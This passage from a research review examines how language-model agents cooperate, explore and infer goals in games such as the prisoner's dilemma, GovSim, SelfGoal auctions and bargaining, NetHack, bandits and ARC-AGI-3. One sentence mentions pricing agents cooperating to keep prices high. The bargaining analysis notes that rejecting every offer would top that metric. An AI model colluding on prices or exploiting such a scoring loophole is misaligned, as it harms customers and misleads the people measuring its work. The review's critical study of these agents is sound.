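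In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 points each per round, and two who defect get 5 each. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 played against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others.

This strategy raised GPT-4's score, though it looks vindictive. GPT-4 made 90 points by defecting for nine rounds against a program that always cooperated, and would have made 72 by cooperating. The program did worse as a result, and the two together made 100 points instead of 154. With a partner that copied GPT-4's last move, continued defection would have left both of them with 5 points a round instead of 8.

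GPT-4 may have been pursuing its own payoff. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the program would defect only once, it defected in every round, which earns the most points. But it played the same way when they changed the probability that the game would continue, although the prospect of future rounds is the main reason to cooperate. Telling GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes got it to cooperate again after a defection, but against a program that cooperates regardless, this would earn it fewer points than defecting.

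*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had three other models play the repeated dilemma against opponents that betrayed them at different rates. Overall, the models cooperated more than people do, so GPT-4's unforgiving play is not typical of language models in general.

GPT-4 did worse in a game called the battle of the sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the football fan gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often settle this by taking turns, so the researchers wrote a program that alternated between football and ballet. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. It matched the program's choice in half of the rounds and scored 50 points, when taking turns would have earned it 85.

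GPT-4 could predict the program's pattern of moves but didn't use its predictions when choosing its own moves. When the researchers asked it for the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round on as a player and from the third as an observer. When it had to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns in the fifth round.

The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, either as it was or told to predict first. In the battle of the sexes, people who faced the predicting version coordinated with it more often and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't change detectably. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

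GPT-4 therefore had the ability it needed to take turns. Its failure to do so was not obviously due to a lack of effort, since it had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. Models that reason before they answer may well predict the other player's move without being asked. Akata and colleagues tested no such model, so their results are for an older generation.

### Five agents and one lake

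In a public goods game, selfish players do well as long as the others contribute. Overusing a shared resource is different, because it can ruin the selfish player too. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation of this called GovSim. Five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month goes like this:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch.
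2. All the catches happen at once, and everyone sees who took how much.
3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and the fishing is over.

If five agents catch 10 tons each, the 50 tons left in the lake double back to 100. By repeating this every month, each agent catches 120 tons over the twelve months of the simulation. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20 tons. If the other four would always stick to 10 tons, an agent that takes the remaining 60 in the first month gets 60 tons instead of 120. Emptying the lake at once is therefore bad play whether an agent cares about the group or only about itself, and makes sense only if it wants to catch more than the others.

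Piatti and colleagues also used two other versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. They worded the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards greed or cooperation. Each model played each of the three versions five times.

The resource lasted the full twelve months in eight of GPT-4o's fifteen runs (53.3%). It also lasted that long in seven runs with Claude 3 Opus, six with GPT-4 Turbo, three with Qwen 110B and one with GPT-4, but in none with the other models. Several of those, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run.

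Lack of skill probably explains much of this. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model to choose a sustainable catch without talking to other agents. No model did so more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long the resource survived. The monthly discussions partly made up for this weakness. Without them, the four best models overused the resource by 22% more.

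A selfish newcomer could easily disrupt a community that had learned restraint. After three months, the researchers added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch fell from 66 to 34.8 units. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less after its first large catch. Taking less would also have served the newcomer's own interest, because its profit depended on there being fish the next month.

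Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models failed to imagine where greedy choices would lead. Moral philosophers test such choices by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that "if everyone takes more than" a certain amount, the shared resource will shrink next month. The resource then survived four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units.

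The added sentence prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also gives the largest sustainable catch for that month, which the agents otherwise had to work out for themselves. A model that can't do this calculation would benefit from the number even if it ignored the moral reasoning. Asking "what if everyone took as much as you?" without giving the number would test whether the moral reasoning helps on its own. With the number included, the sentence is a detailed instruction, and the improvement shows that the agents could follow a limit once they had one.

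The GovSim results above come from models released by mid-2024. Judging by how well frontier models played Shadarevian and colleagues' card games in 2026, current models should find it much easier to calculate a sustainable catch. They would not necessarily keep to it when another agent takes more.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Better reasoning could help an agent see that it can earn more by free-riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game for seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. Before contributing, the agents chose between two groups, only one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, and a punishment cost 1 and took 3 away.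 Counting the 20 tokens set aside for rewards and punishments, each agent made 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

The prompt explained the rules but deliberately gave no objective, so the agents had to decide for themselves what doing well meant.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
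| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models in the table answer without long reasoning, while the others were trained to reason at length. Every reasoning model contributed less on average than any of the first four. People in the experiment the game is based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama 3.3's average.

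However, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort. If reasoning itself eroded cooperation, the average should have fallen. Its contributions also became more extreme at high effort, with at least 15 tokens in 66% of cases and at most 5 in 30%. The reasoning models differ from the others in training data and much else, and all of them come from one company, so the gap between the two groups could have another cause.

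The groups that free-rode did not earn much. GPT-4o's agents earned the most, and o1-mini's earned slightly less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort earned the least. It contributed a fair amount, but it also used punishment more, relative to rewards, than any other model, and each punishment removes a total of 4 tokens from the two players involved. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the table doesn't show how a single free-rider would do among generous partners. In the five-player game above, it would get 52 tokens and each of the others would get 32.

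Changing only the amount of reasoning within one model is a cleaner test. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its average contribution in the public goods game fell from about 11.8 tokens to 8.8. In the diner's dilemma, its share of costly orders rose from 4% to 82.5%. Both changes were larger than the variation between ordinary runs. Here the prompt did state an objective, which in the public goods game was the agent's own token count, so some of the apparent drop in cooperation may come from following the instructions more closely.

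Whether reasoning helps or hurts cooperation seems to depend on what the agent reasons about. GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to think about the other player's next move, and the agents in GovSim lasted longer when given a sentence about what happens if everyone takes too much. In a public goods game, an agent that works out the payoffs will find that each token it contributes leaves it with less, whereas in GovSim's fishing game it will find that taking less now leaves it better off later. If this is right, a good reasoner with a selfish objective should free-ride in the first game and protect the stock in the second. Running the same models through both games would be a simple test.

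The reasoning models in the table are from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not describe current systems. Bin Tareaf's 2026 experiments included one reasoning model, which was the only model to adapt to his altered ultimatum game. It seems to have followed the payoffs more closely than the others, but that did not necessarily make it less cooperative.

Cooperation between agents isn't always good either, since shops' pricing agents can harm customers by cooperating to keep prices high.

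### Famous games and fragile wording

The solutions to all these games appear in textbooks and on many web pages, so an agent that picks 0 in the guessing game may have reasoned its way down from 50, or it may have recalled the answer.

Huang and colleagues have some evidence of this in GPT-4o. When they told it that the other players were smart and would always choose 0, it chose 0. When they told it only that the others were smart, it reached 0 within a few rounds. But when they told it that the others were stupid and would choose at random, its own choices looked random, when it should have picked about 33. This last case is the easiest of the three for a player who understands the game, because it takes only one step of reasoning, but it would be the hardest for a player who mainly remembers that the answer is 0.

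Changing a game's numbers is a broader test of whether a model understands the rules. In one version of the public goods game, Huang and colleagues multiplied the pot by zero, so contributed tokens vanished. GPT-3.5 still contributed about as much as before. Nobody benefits from tokens that disappear, so its contributions in the normal game more likely came from not understanding the rules than from generosity. In the guessing game, its average guess was 34.59 both when the target was two thirds of the average and when it was half. In experiments, people's guesses averaged 36.73 for two thirds and 27.05 for half.

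Llama 3.1 70B did adjust its contributions to the payoffs. It contributed about 0.9 of its 20 tokens when the pot vanished, 1.3 when the researchers doubled it and 3.4 when they quadrupled it. With ten players, contributing is a personal loss in all three versions, but the benefit to the others grows from one version to the next. Neither a memorised rule to contribute nothing nor perfect selfishness would produce this pattern. It looks like slight generosity that increases with the benefit to others.

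Even close agreement with human behaviour doesn't show whether a model is reasoning from the rules or recalling published results, because the results of the human experiments are also on the internet. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that models can reproduce average human behaviour in a set of cooperation games. The researchers then had the models make predictions for payoffs outside the original set, and registered the predictions before anyone had tested those payoffs on people. A model can't have memorised results that don't exist yet, so human experiments with the new payoffs would be a fair test. But a model could pass this test and still be bad at pursuing a goal, because people often don't maximise their payoffs in these games.

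Wording matters in these games too. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write four alternative versions of each prompt. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-3.5's share of costly orders ranged from 0% to 57% depending on the version. This makes the jump from 4% to 82.5% after "think step by step" less impressive, because rewording alone produced a change more than half as large. One rewording also accidentally changed the rules of the guessing game by replacing the average of the players' numbers with the median, although the researchers had checked the new prompts by hand.

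The stronger models behaved more consistently across versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's costly orders ranged from 18% to 29%, and it contributed almost nothing to the public goods game in any version. Akata and colleagues varied the order and names of the options, the payoff units (points, dollars or coins) and the cover story. GPT-4 did not take turns in any combination. It also remained unforgiving in nearly all of them, with mutual cooperation above 10% in only two versions, both with payoffs in coins.

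These games can still test goal pursuit even if agents are sensitive to wording. An agent that pursues a payoff should play differently when the payoffs change in a way that matters, but not when only the wording changes. GPT-3.5 did the reverse in the public goods game. Its average contribution varied between about 10 and 15 tokens across wordings, but changed little when the pot was made worthless. The number of tokens it would have at the end therefore did not guide its choices in that game.

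## What added guidance and feedback change

GPT-4 began to take turns in the battle of the sexes once Akata and colleagues had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This request added no information about the game. If additions like this reliably improve play, agents that receive only a goal leave some of their ability unused. Other additions supply knowledge the agent lacked, so it matters who writes the guidance and whether the agent could have learned the same thing from feedback.

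### A tree of subgoals

Yang and colleagues built SelfGoal, a harness in which a model writes its own guidance while it plays. The user supplies only the rules and a high-level goal. It works like this:

1. **Root.** The goal becomes the root of a tree, and the harness asks the model for subgoals. As an example, the prompt points out that people look for food and shelter because both serve survival.
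2. **Search.** Before each move, the harness describes the situation and lists the leaves of the tree, i.e. the subgoals that the model has not yet broken down further. The model picks the five that look most useful.
3. **Act.** The harness adds those five to the prompt, and the model makes its move.
4. **Decompose.** The harness reports what happened and asks the model to break each of the five into more specific subgoals.
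5. **Filter.** The harness compares each new subgoal with the existing leaves by cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 for a perfect match. Those below a threshold join the tree, and the harness discards the rest as repetition.
6. **Stop.** After several rounds in a row without a new subgoal, the tree stops growing.

Only the prompt changes during play. The model itself stays the same.

One of the test games is an auction of fifteen items, each worth between $2,000 and $10,000. The items come up in random order. Four bidders start with $20,000 each and hear the highest bid so far before they raise it or withdraw. Each bidder's goal is to make more profit than the others.

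Suppose the agent has $7,000 left. Bidding has reached $5,000 for an item it thinks is worth $6,000, and an item worth $10,000 is still to come. The agent selects "assess potential profit margin" and "assess remaining budget", both from the published auction tree. A bid of $5,500 would earn at most $500 and leave too little for the later item, so the agent withdraws. A rival gets the item for $5,000 and has $4,000 left.

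The harness now prompts the model for finer subgoals. The filter discards one, saving money for valuable items, because the tree already contains something similar. Another, working out how much each rival can still spend, is added to the tree. When the $10,000 item comes up, the agent selects this subgoal and finds that no rival has more than $4,000. It bids $4,500 and makes a $5,500 profit.

Yang and colleagues compared SelfGoal with four earlier methods:

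- ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before each action.
- ADAPT breaks a task into smaller ones when the model cannot carry it out, and repeats this for the smaller ones if necessary.
- Reflexion has the model look back at a failed attempt, diagnose what went wrong and write a new plan.
- CLIN keeps a list of lessons about causes, each in a form such as "X may be necessary to Y".

Reflexion normally works between attempts at a task. Yang and colleagues had both Reflexion and CLIN update their notes after every step of a single game, so the results may understate how well these two methods can perform.

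### Results in four games

The seven models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two models from Mistral and two sizes of Qwen 1.5, all released before mid-2024. The researchers ran the public goods game and the guessing game 20 times each, with five copies of the same agent playing each other. The tree carried over between rounds. They ran the auction and a bargaining game 10 times each, and in the auction the agent always faced three GPT-3.5 bidders.

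In the bargaining game, the agent plays Alice and GPT-3.5 plays Bob. They divide a few books, hats and balls, which each of them values differently, up to a total of 10. If they don't agree within ten rounds of talk, both get nothing. Alice's goal is to minimize the gap between their profits, whatever her own profit is.

These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Measure | ReAct | Best of the other three earlier methods | SelfGoal |
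|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of tokens contributed (lower counts as better) | 19.55% | 16.70% (ADAPT) | 11.95% |
| Guessing: 100 minus the average guess | 92.57 | 94.41 (Reflexion) | 94.54 |
| Auction: skill rating | 36.46 | 38.98 (CLIN) | 39.02 |
| Bargaining: average profit gap (lower is better) | 1.94 | 1.80 (ADAPT) | 1.71 |

SelfGoal came first in 26 of 28 comparisons across seven models and four games. The two exceptions were in the guessing game, where Reflexion did slightly better with Mixtral (89.73 against 89.50) and ReAct did slightly better with Gemini (77.90 against 77.33). Some of the 26 wins are practically ties, such as 42.19% against ADAPT's 42.25% in the public goods game with GPT-3.5, where lower is better.

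The table of results has no margins of error. The auction scores are TrueSkill ratings, which estimate skill from how players rank against each other. In a side experiment with GPT-3.5, Yang and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 3.2 points either way for these ratings, which is more than the 2.56 points GPT-4 Turbo gained with SelfGoal over ReAct. The consistent direction of the results is therefore better evidence for SelfGoal than any single figure.

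The choice of model mattered more than the method in the auction. SelfGoal raised GPT-3.5's rating from 22.85 to 27.40, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 36.46 with plain ReAct. Yang and colleagues write that larger models gain more from SelfGoal, but in the auction GPT-3.5 gained more than GPT-4 Turbo, and the small Qwen model gained more than the large one. Newer models often plan at length before they answer, so they may gain even less. The opponents were always three GPT-3.5 bidders, and a strategy that works against them could fail against better ones.

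### What the scores reward

In the public goods game, each agent was told to maximise its own tokens, and the researchers counted low contributions as success. But all five players were copies of the same agent, and the pot doubled, so a player who started with 20 tokens ended up, on average, with 20 plus the average contribution. GPT-4 Turbo's agents would have ended a round with about 23.9 tokens each using ReAct and about 22.4 using SelfGoal. SelfGoal therefore moved the agents closer to the Nash equilibrium but would have reduced the tokens they were told to maximise.

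The published tree for this game also contains many subgoals about forming alliances and establishing communication, which are of little use when a player's only move is a private contribution.

A failed negotiation gets the best possible bargaining score, because both sides get nothing and the gap between them is zero. An agent playing Alice would score better than GPT-4 Turbo did if it rejected every offer. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded failed negotiations, so a smaller average gap could come from fairer deals or from fewer deals.

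An example in the SelfGoal paper shows how literally an agent can take this goal. Alice values the hat at $6, each of two balls at $2 and the book at nothing. Bob values the book at $8, the hat at $2 and the balls at nothing. With SelfGoal, Mistral-7B follows a subgoal to ask clarifying questions and learns Bob's values. It then proposes that Alice take the hat and one ball, Bob take the book, and both give up the other ball. Each gets $8. If Alice had kept the second ball, she would have had $10 and Bob would still have had $8, but under this goal she was to ignore her own profit.

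Yang and colleagues contrast this with the same model using ADAPT, which offers an even split without asking Bob anything. Alice gets the hat and a ball, and Bob gets the book and a ball. The researchers report profits of $8 for Alice and $10 for Bob, but the ball is worth nothing to Bob in the example, so his profit is also $8. Asking questions was the better method, though it led to the same profits in this case.

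### Is the knowledge already there?

The subtitle of the SelfGoal paper claims that agents "already know how to achieve high-level goals". GPT-3.5's gain in the auction supports this, because the model wrote its own subgoal tree. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the model had not been fully using its abilities.

However, GPT-3.5's rating rose by a further 2.87 points in the auction and 3.10 in bargaining when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the tree. More effort might have closed some of that gap, but part of it probably came from advice that GPT-3.5 could not have written.

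The agents did best when the filter kept a moderate amount of advice. The researchers varied its similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.6, the filter discarded so much advice that the tree stayed shallow and vague, and the agents did worst. At 0.9, it let through many near-duplicates and results fell below their peak, probably because the model selected several versions of the same advice and missed other useful subgoals.

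SelfGoal also uses far more computation than ReAct. With GPT-3.5 in the auction, it used about 1.72 million tokens, compared with 0.30 million for ReAct. Yang and colleagues call this roughly five times the computation, though the ratio of token counts is closer to six. They did not test ReAct with the same number of tokens, which it could have used to reason longer or compare several candidate bids. Extra computation doesn't fully explain SelfGoal's results, though, because ADAPT used almost three times as many tokens as ReAct and got a slightly lower rating.

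The clearest evidence that added guidance helps comes from ScienceWorld, a text environment without opponents or equilibria, where agents do tasks such as finding a fruit. SelfGoal raised GPT-4o mini's average score there from 20.68 to 24.34, and from 10.70 to 15.14 on the longest tasks.

### Advice from people in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player descends through about fifty randomly generated levels to fetch an amulet. Even experienced players usually die on the way. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the game through a harness called NetPlay. The harness described the level in words and offered ready-made skills, such as exploring the level or picking up an object. When something important happened, such as a new monster appearing, it interrupted the current skill and prompted the model to choose its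 next action.

When told only to win, the agent averaged 285 points over 20 games. A simple program with seven fixed rules averaged 250, and autoascend, a much more elaborate program that won a NetHack competition in 2021, averaged 11,342.

The researchers then wrote a guide for the agent. It contained some of autoascend's strategies, such as gaining experience on the first two levels and eating only freshly killed monsters, and warnings about the agent's earlier mistakes. Over ten games with the guide, the agent survived about twice as long and averaged 405 points. Scores varied so much between games that the rise in points could be due to chance.

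Guidance had a larger effect in small test rooms with a single task, which the agent tried five times in each version:

| Task | Successes with the task alone | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a statue with a wand | 1 | 5, when told to stand beside the statue and aim at it |
| Put every object into a magic bag | 1 | 3, when told how to use the bag's menu |
| Carry two heavy objects past monsters | 1 | 4, when told to kill the monsters first, carry one object at a time and teleport |
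| Get past a boulder in a corridor | 1 | 3, when told to remove boulders in its way; 5, when also told which tools to use and how |

The boulder task separates two kinds of help. The instruction "Remove any boulders" gives a subgoal but no method, and with it the agent found a method in three of five runs. Without it, the agent often kept exploring and ignored the boulder, so it had some ability to solve the problem but did not apply it. The wand advice corrects a mistake about how the game works. The agent had been standing on top of the statue and hitting itself. Five runs per version are too few to say much about the smaller differences.

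A guide can't cover everything in a full game of NetHack. The guided agent often starved because it followed the advice to stay on the early levels and ran out of monsters to eat. It also failed to correct itself when the game's messages showed a mistake. In one run, a bug in the harness kept listing a dagger that the agent's pet had already taken. The agent kept trying to pick it up, despite messages that there was nothing to pick up.

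### Learning which button pays

An agent that has no advice for a situation has to learn from feedback. Researchers isolate this skill with bandit problems, in which the agent chooses among several buttons. Each button gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. The agent sees the result only for the button it pressed, so it has to use some presses to find out which button is best.

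*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) mainly used a game with five buttons. One button gave a point 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Over a hundred rounds, pressing only the best button earns 60 points on average, and pressing only one of the others earns 40.

A greedy player tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average so far. Suppose the best button pays nothing on its first try, which happens 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four pays. The best button's average is now 0, and the other button's average can never fall back to 0. The greedy player will therefore never press the best button again. The probability of this is

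0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 0.35,

so a greedy player locks itself out in at least a third of games.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) prevents this by adding a bonus to buttons that the player has rarely tried. One version scores each button as

average reward + √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the total number of presses and *n* the number for that button. After 20 presses, a button that has paid 9 times out of 15 scores 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. A button that failed on its only try scores 0 + 1.73, so the player gives it another chance.

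Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy player. In over 60% of its 500-round games, it pressed the best button only a few times. Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often until the end.

The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to balance exploring against using what it had learned, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of the number of presses and average reward for each button. It failed without the summary, so the harness had to do part of the learning for the agent. This is easy with five buttons but hard in a game where situations rarely repeat.

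*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones tried 65%. When the models could not write out their reasoning, they tried about a quarter of the buttons. They hardly tried any new buttons after the first ten presses.

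The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, regardless of the reward. The largest model mostly avoided this but was still greedy. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, yet 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy. This resembles GPT-4's failure to use its own predictions in the battle of the sexes. The prompt called for short reasoning and the harness limited each reply to 256 tokens, so models that reason at length may do better.

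Schmied and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward. The models explored more and followed their own reasoning more often, though their exploration still fell short of the best strategies.

These models are old or small, so their results don't show how well a 2026 frontier model would do on the same buttons. Some recent work suggests that exploration is still a problem. Gemini 3 Pro Preview explored too little in most of its failed *OdysseyArena* runs, though this doesn't show how often it does so overall. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meanings of words bias how models explore, so an agent may favour an option because of its name. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a method for improving exploration without training, still gives the agent a summary of each button's presses and average reward.

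### Feedback that changes the model

An agent can keep what it learns from feedback as notes in its prompt, or developers can use the feedback to change the model. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. After each attempt at a task, the model reviews what it did and produces a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the task it completed, a judgement of whether it succeeded, and a written lesson.

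The score lets the model learn from failed attempts that made progress. Suppose its best average success rate on a shopping task so far is 25%. A failed attempt that it scores as 60% complete gets a bonus of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. Once its success rate has reached 75%, the same attempt gets no bonus. Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a high total reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and two puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In MineSweeper, the player uses numbers to work out where the mines are. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model completed.

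| Method | Changes the model? | Household | Shopping | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt only | No | 16.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| ReAct | No | 31.2 | 19.5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Reflexion | No | 42.7 | 28.8 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| MemRL, a growing memory of past attempts | No | 21.4 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| RetroAgent, which also trains the reviewing | Yes | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

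Some of these figures come from earlier papers, so the conditions may not match exactly, but the differences are large. Written reflection helped with household tasks and shopping but hardly at all with the puzzles. Perhaps a shopping lesson, such as checking the colour before buying, carries over to the next task, while each new puzzle needs its own solution. Training the model itself improved it far more, but someone who only gives an existing agent a goal usually can't do that.

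Lessons from experience can also hurt performance. In a version of the shopping experiment without the bonus for promising failures, the model completed 74.7% of tasks with no lessons. Supplying the lessons from the most similar past tasks lowered this to 70.1%, and also favouring lessons that had worked before lowered it to 69.5%, though both figures varied a lot between runs. Adding a UCB bonus for rarely used lessons raised success to 78.6%. Without this UCB bonus, the harness kept reusing a small set of lessons, much as a greedy player keeps pressing the same few buttons.

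Some lessons were also false. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found invented content in 15.1% of the lessons that the untrained reviewer drew from successes and 8.8% of those from failures. Showing the reviewer a success and a failure side by side lowered these figures to 11.9% and 3.8%.

By the end of training, RetroAgent had learned most of what the lessons contained. Without access to them, its first-attempt success rate on shopping tasks fell only from 82.3% to 77.1%. It solved 99% of the tasks within three attempts with or without the lessons, compared with 97.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, so its main advantage was solving tasks in fewer attempts. *Learning to Explore* (2026) likewise trains agents to judge when and how to explore. RetroAgent's training depends on the environment reporting whether each attempt succeeded, so someone must define success beforehand.

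## Games whose rules and objective are not stated

In almost every experiment so far, the agent knew the rules before its first move, and usually the objective too. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, the agent is told neither. The ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026 to test how efficiently AI systems learn something new. To play them, an agent needs goal inference, which means working out the objective from observation.

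### What the agent sees

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells on each turn, each cell in one of 16 colours, and a list of legal actions. The list can include a click on any cell, an undo key, and five keys with names such as ACTION3. The prompt tells the agent that it is playing a game and that "Your goal is to win", but not what counts as winning.

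ARC-AGI-3 games award no points along the way. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model gets only the new grid and the number of the current level after each action. The only sign of success is moving to the next level. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and takes the place of instructions, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned.

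The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A player can infer from a familiar object a goal that the game doesn't have, as Arghal and colleagues' agent seems to have done with a useless key.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which 458 members of the public got the same prompt as the models and one attempt at each game. They earned an extra $5 for every game they completed. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had completed.

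### Claude Opus 4.7 plays ka59

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* follows two models from the spring of 2026 through the 25 public games. The games have four-character names that give nothing away. In ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 played like this:

1. **Objects.** The first grid contains two characters and two targets. Opus 4.7 recognises this layout.
2. **A theory of the controls.** It tries clicking and concludes that a click teleports the active character. This is wrong.
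3. **A win.** After 37 actions the first level ends. The clicks happened to work, although the explanation for them was mistaken.
4. **A guess about success.** The second level requires the player to match shapes and push things. By now Opus 4.7 has settled on "click each target to fill it", and it never completes the level.

The agent's guess in the last step was reasonable, since it agreed with the only win the agent had seen. When a level ends, the player learns that the last position counted as a win, but not which feature of it mattered, so a lucky win can strengthen a wrong theory. The game isn't easy for people either. Of the ten who tried it, three never got past the first level and three completed all seven.

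In the game cd82, the player has to recreate a picture shown in the top left corner by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Eight of eleven people completed it. Opus 4.7 learned the controls but did not work out the goal, and it scored zero. It knew by step 4 that ACTION3 turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had seen what ACTION5 did with the paint, but it never connected either fact with the picture. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or for Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour.

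The descriptions of GPT-5.5's thinking come from separate runs in which ARC Prize asked the model to explain itself more fully, so its thinking in the official runs may have differed. Coding agents reviewed the logs first, and people then checked the findings.

### Counting actions

An agent could complete a level by trying everything, so ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the agent's number of actions on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. To get the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the first-time players who completed the level by how few actions they took and uses the one in the middle. If four or five people completed it, the baseline is the third-best count. The score for a completed level is then

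min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

and an unfinished level scores zero. Because of the square, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Thinking costs nothing, however long it takes.

The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels, with each level's weight equal to its number. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The overall score is the average over all games.

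The game ar25, in which pieces move as mirror images, provides real numbers. It has eight levels, so the weights add up to 36. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 136 actions and got a score of 0.15% for the game. That implies a human baseline of about 32 actions:

(32/136)² = 0.055, and 0.055/36 = 0.0015.

Its successor did much better on the same level. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 stated the mirror rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions. Against the same 32-action baseline, its level score is (32/24)², or 1.78, capped at 1.15. If it had cleared no other level, its score for the game would still have been at most 1/36, or 2.8%.

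An earlier experiment supports the emphasis on few actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that keeps track of the positions it has visited and decides which actions to try next, without any training. On six preview games it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on the language models of the time. A program can thus complete many levels without inferring the goal, so completing a level in few actions is better evidence of goal inference than completion alone.

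The forum post *momom2's Shortform* criticizes the metric as close to binary, with an agent either matching good human players or scoring almost nothing. That overstates the problem, since an agent that completes every level with 1.4 times the baseline number of actions still scores 51%. But the same score could also come from solving about half of the games efficiently.

The critic has a stronger case against the claim that humans score 100%, which means only that at least two people completed each game. People completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

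### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their makers' servers, and keeps another 55 for a competition. A high score on the public games proves little by itself. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

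ARC Prize measured the following scores on the semi-private games. It used a minimal harness, now called the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only what it writes down.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

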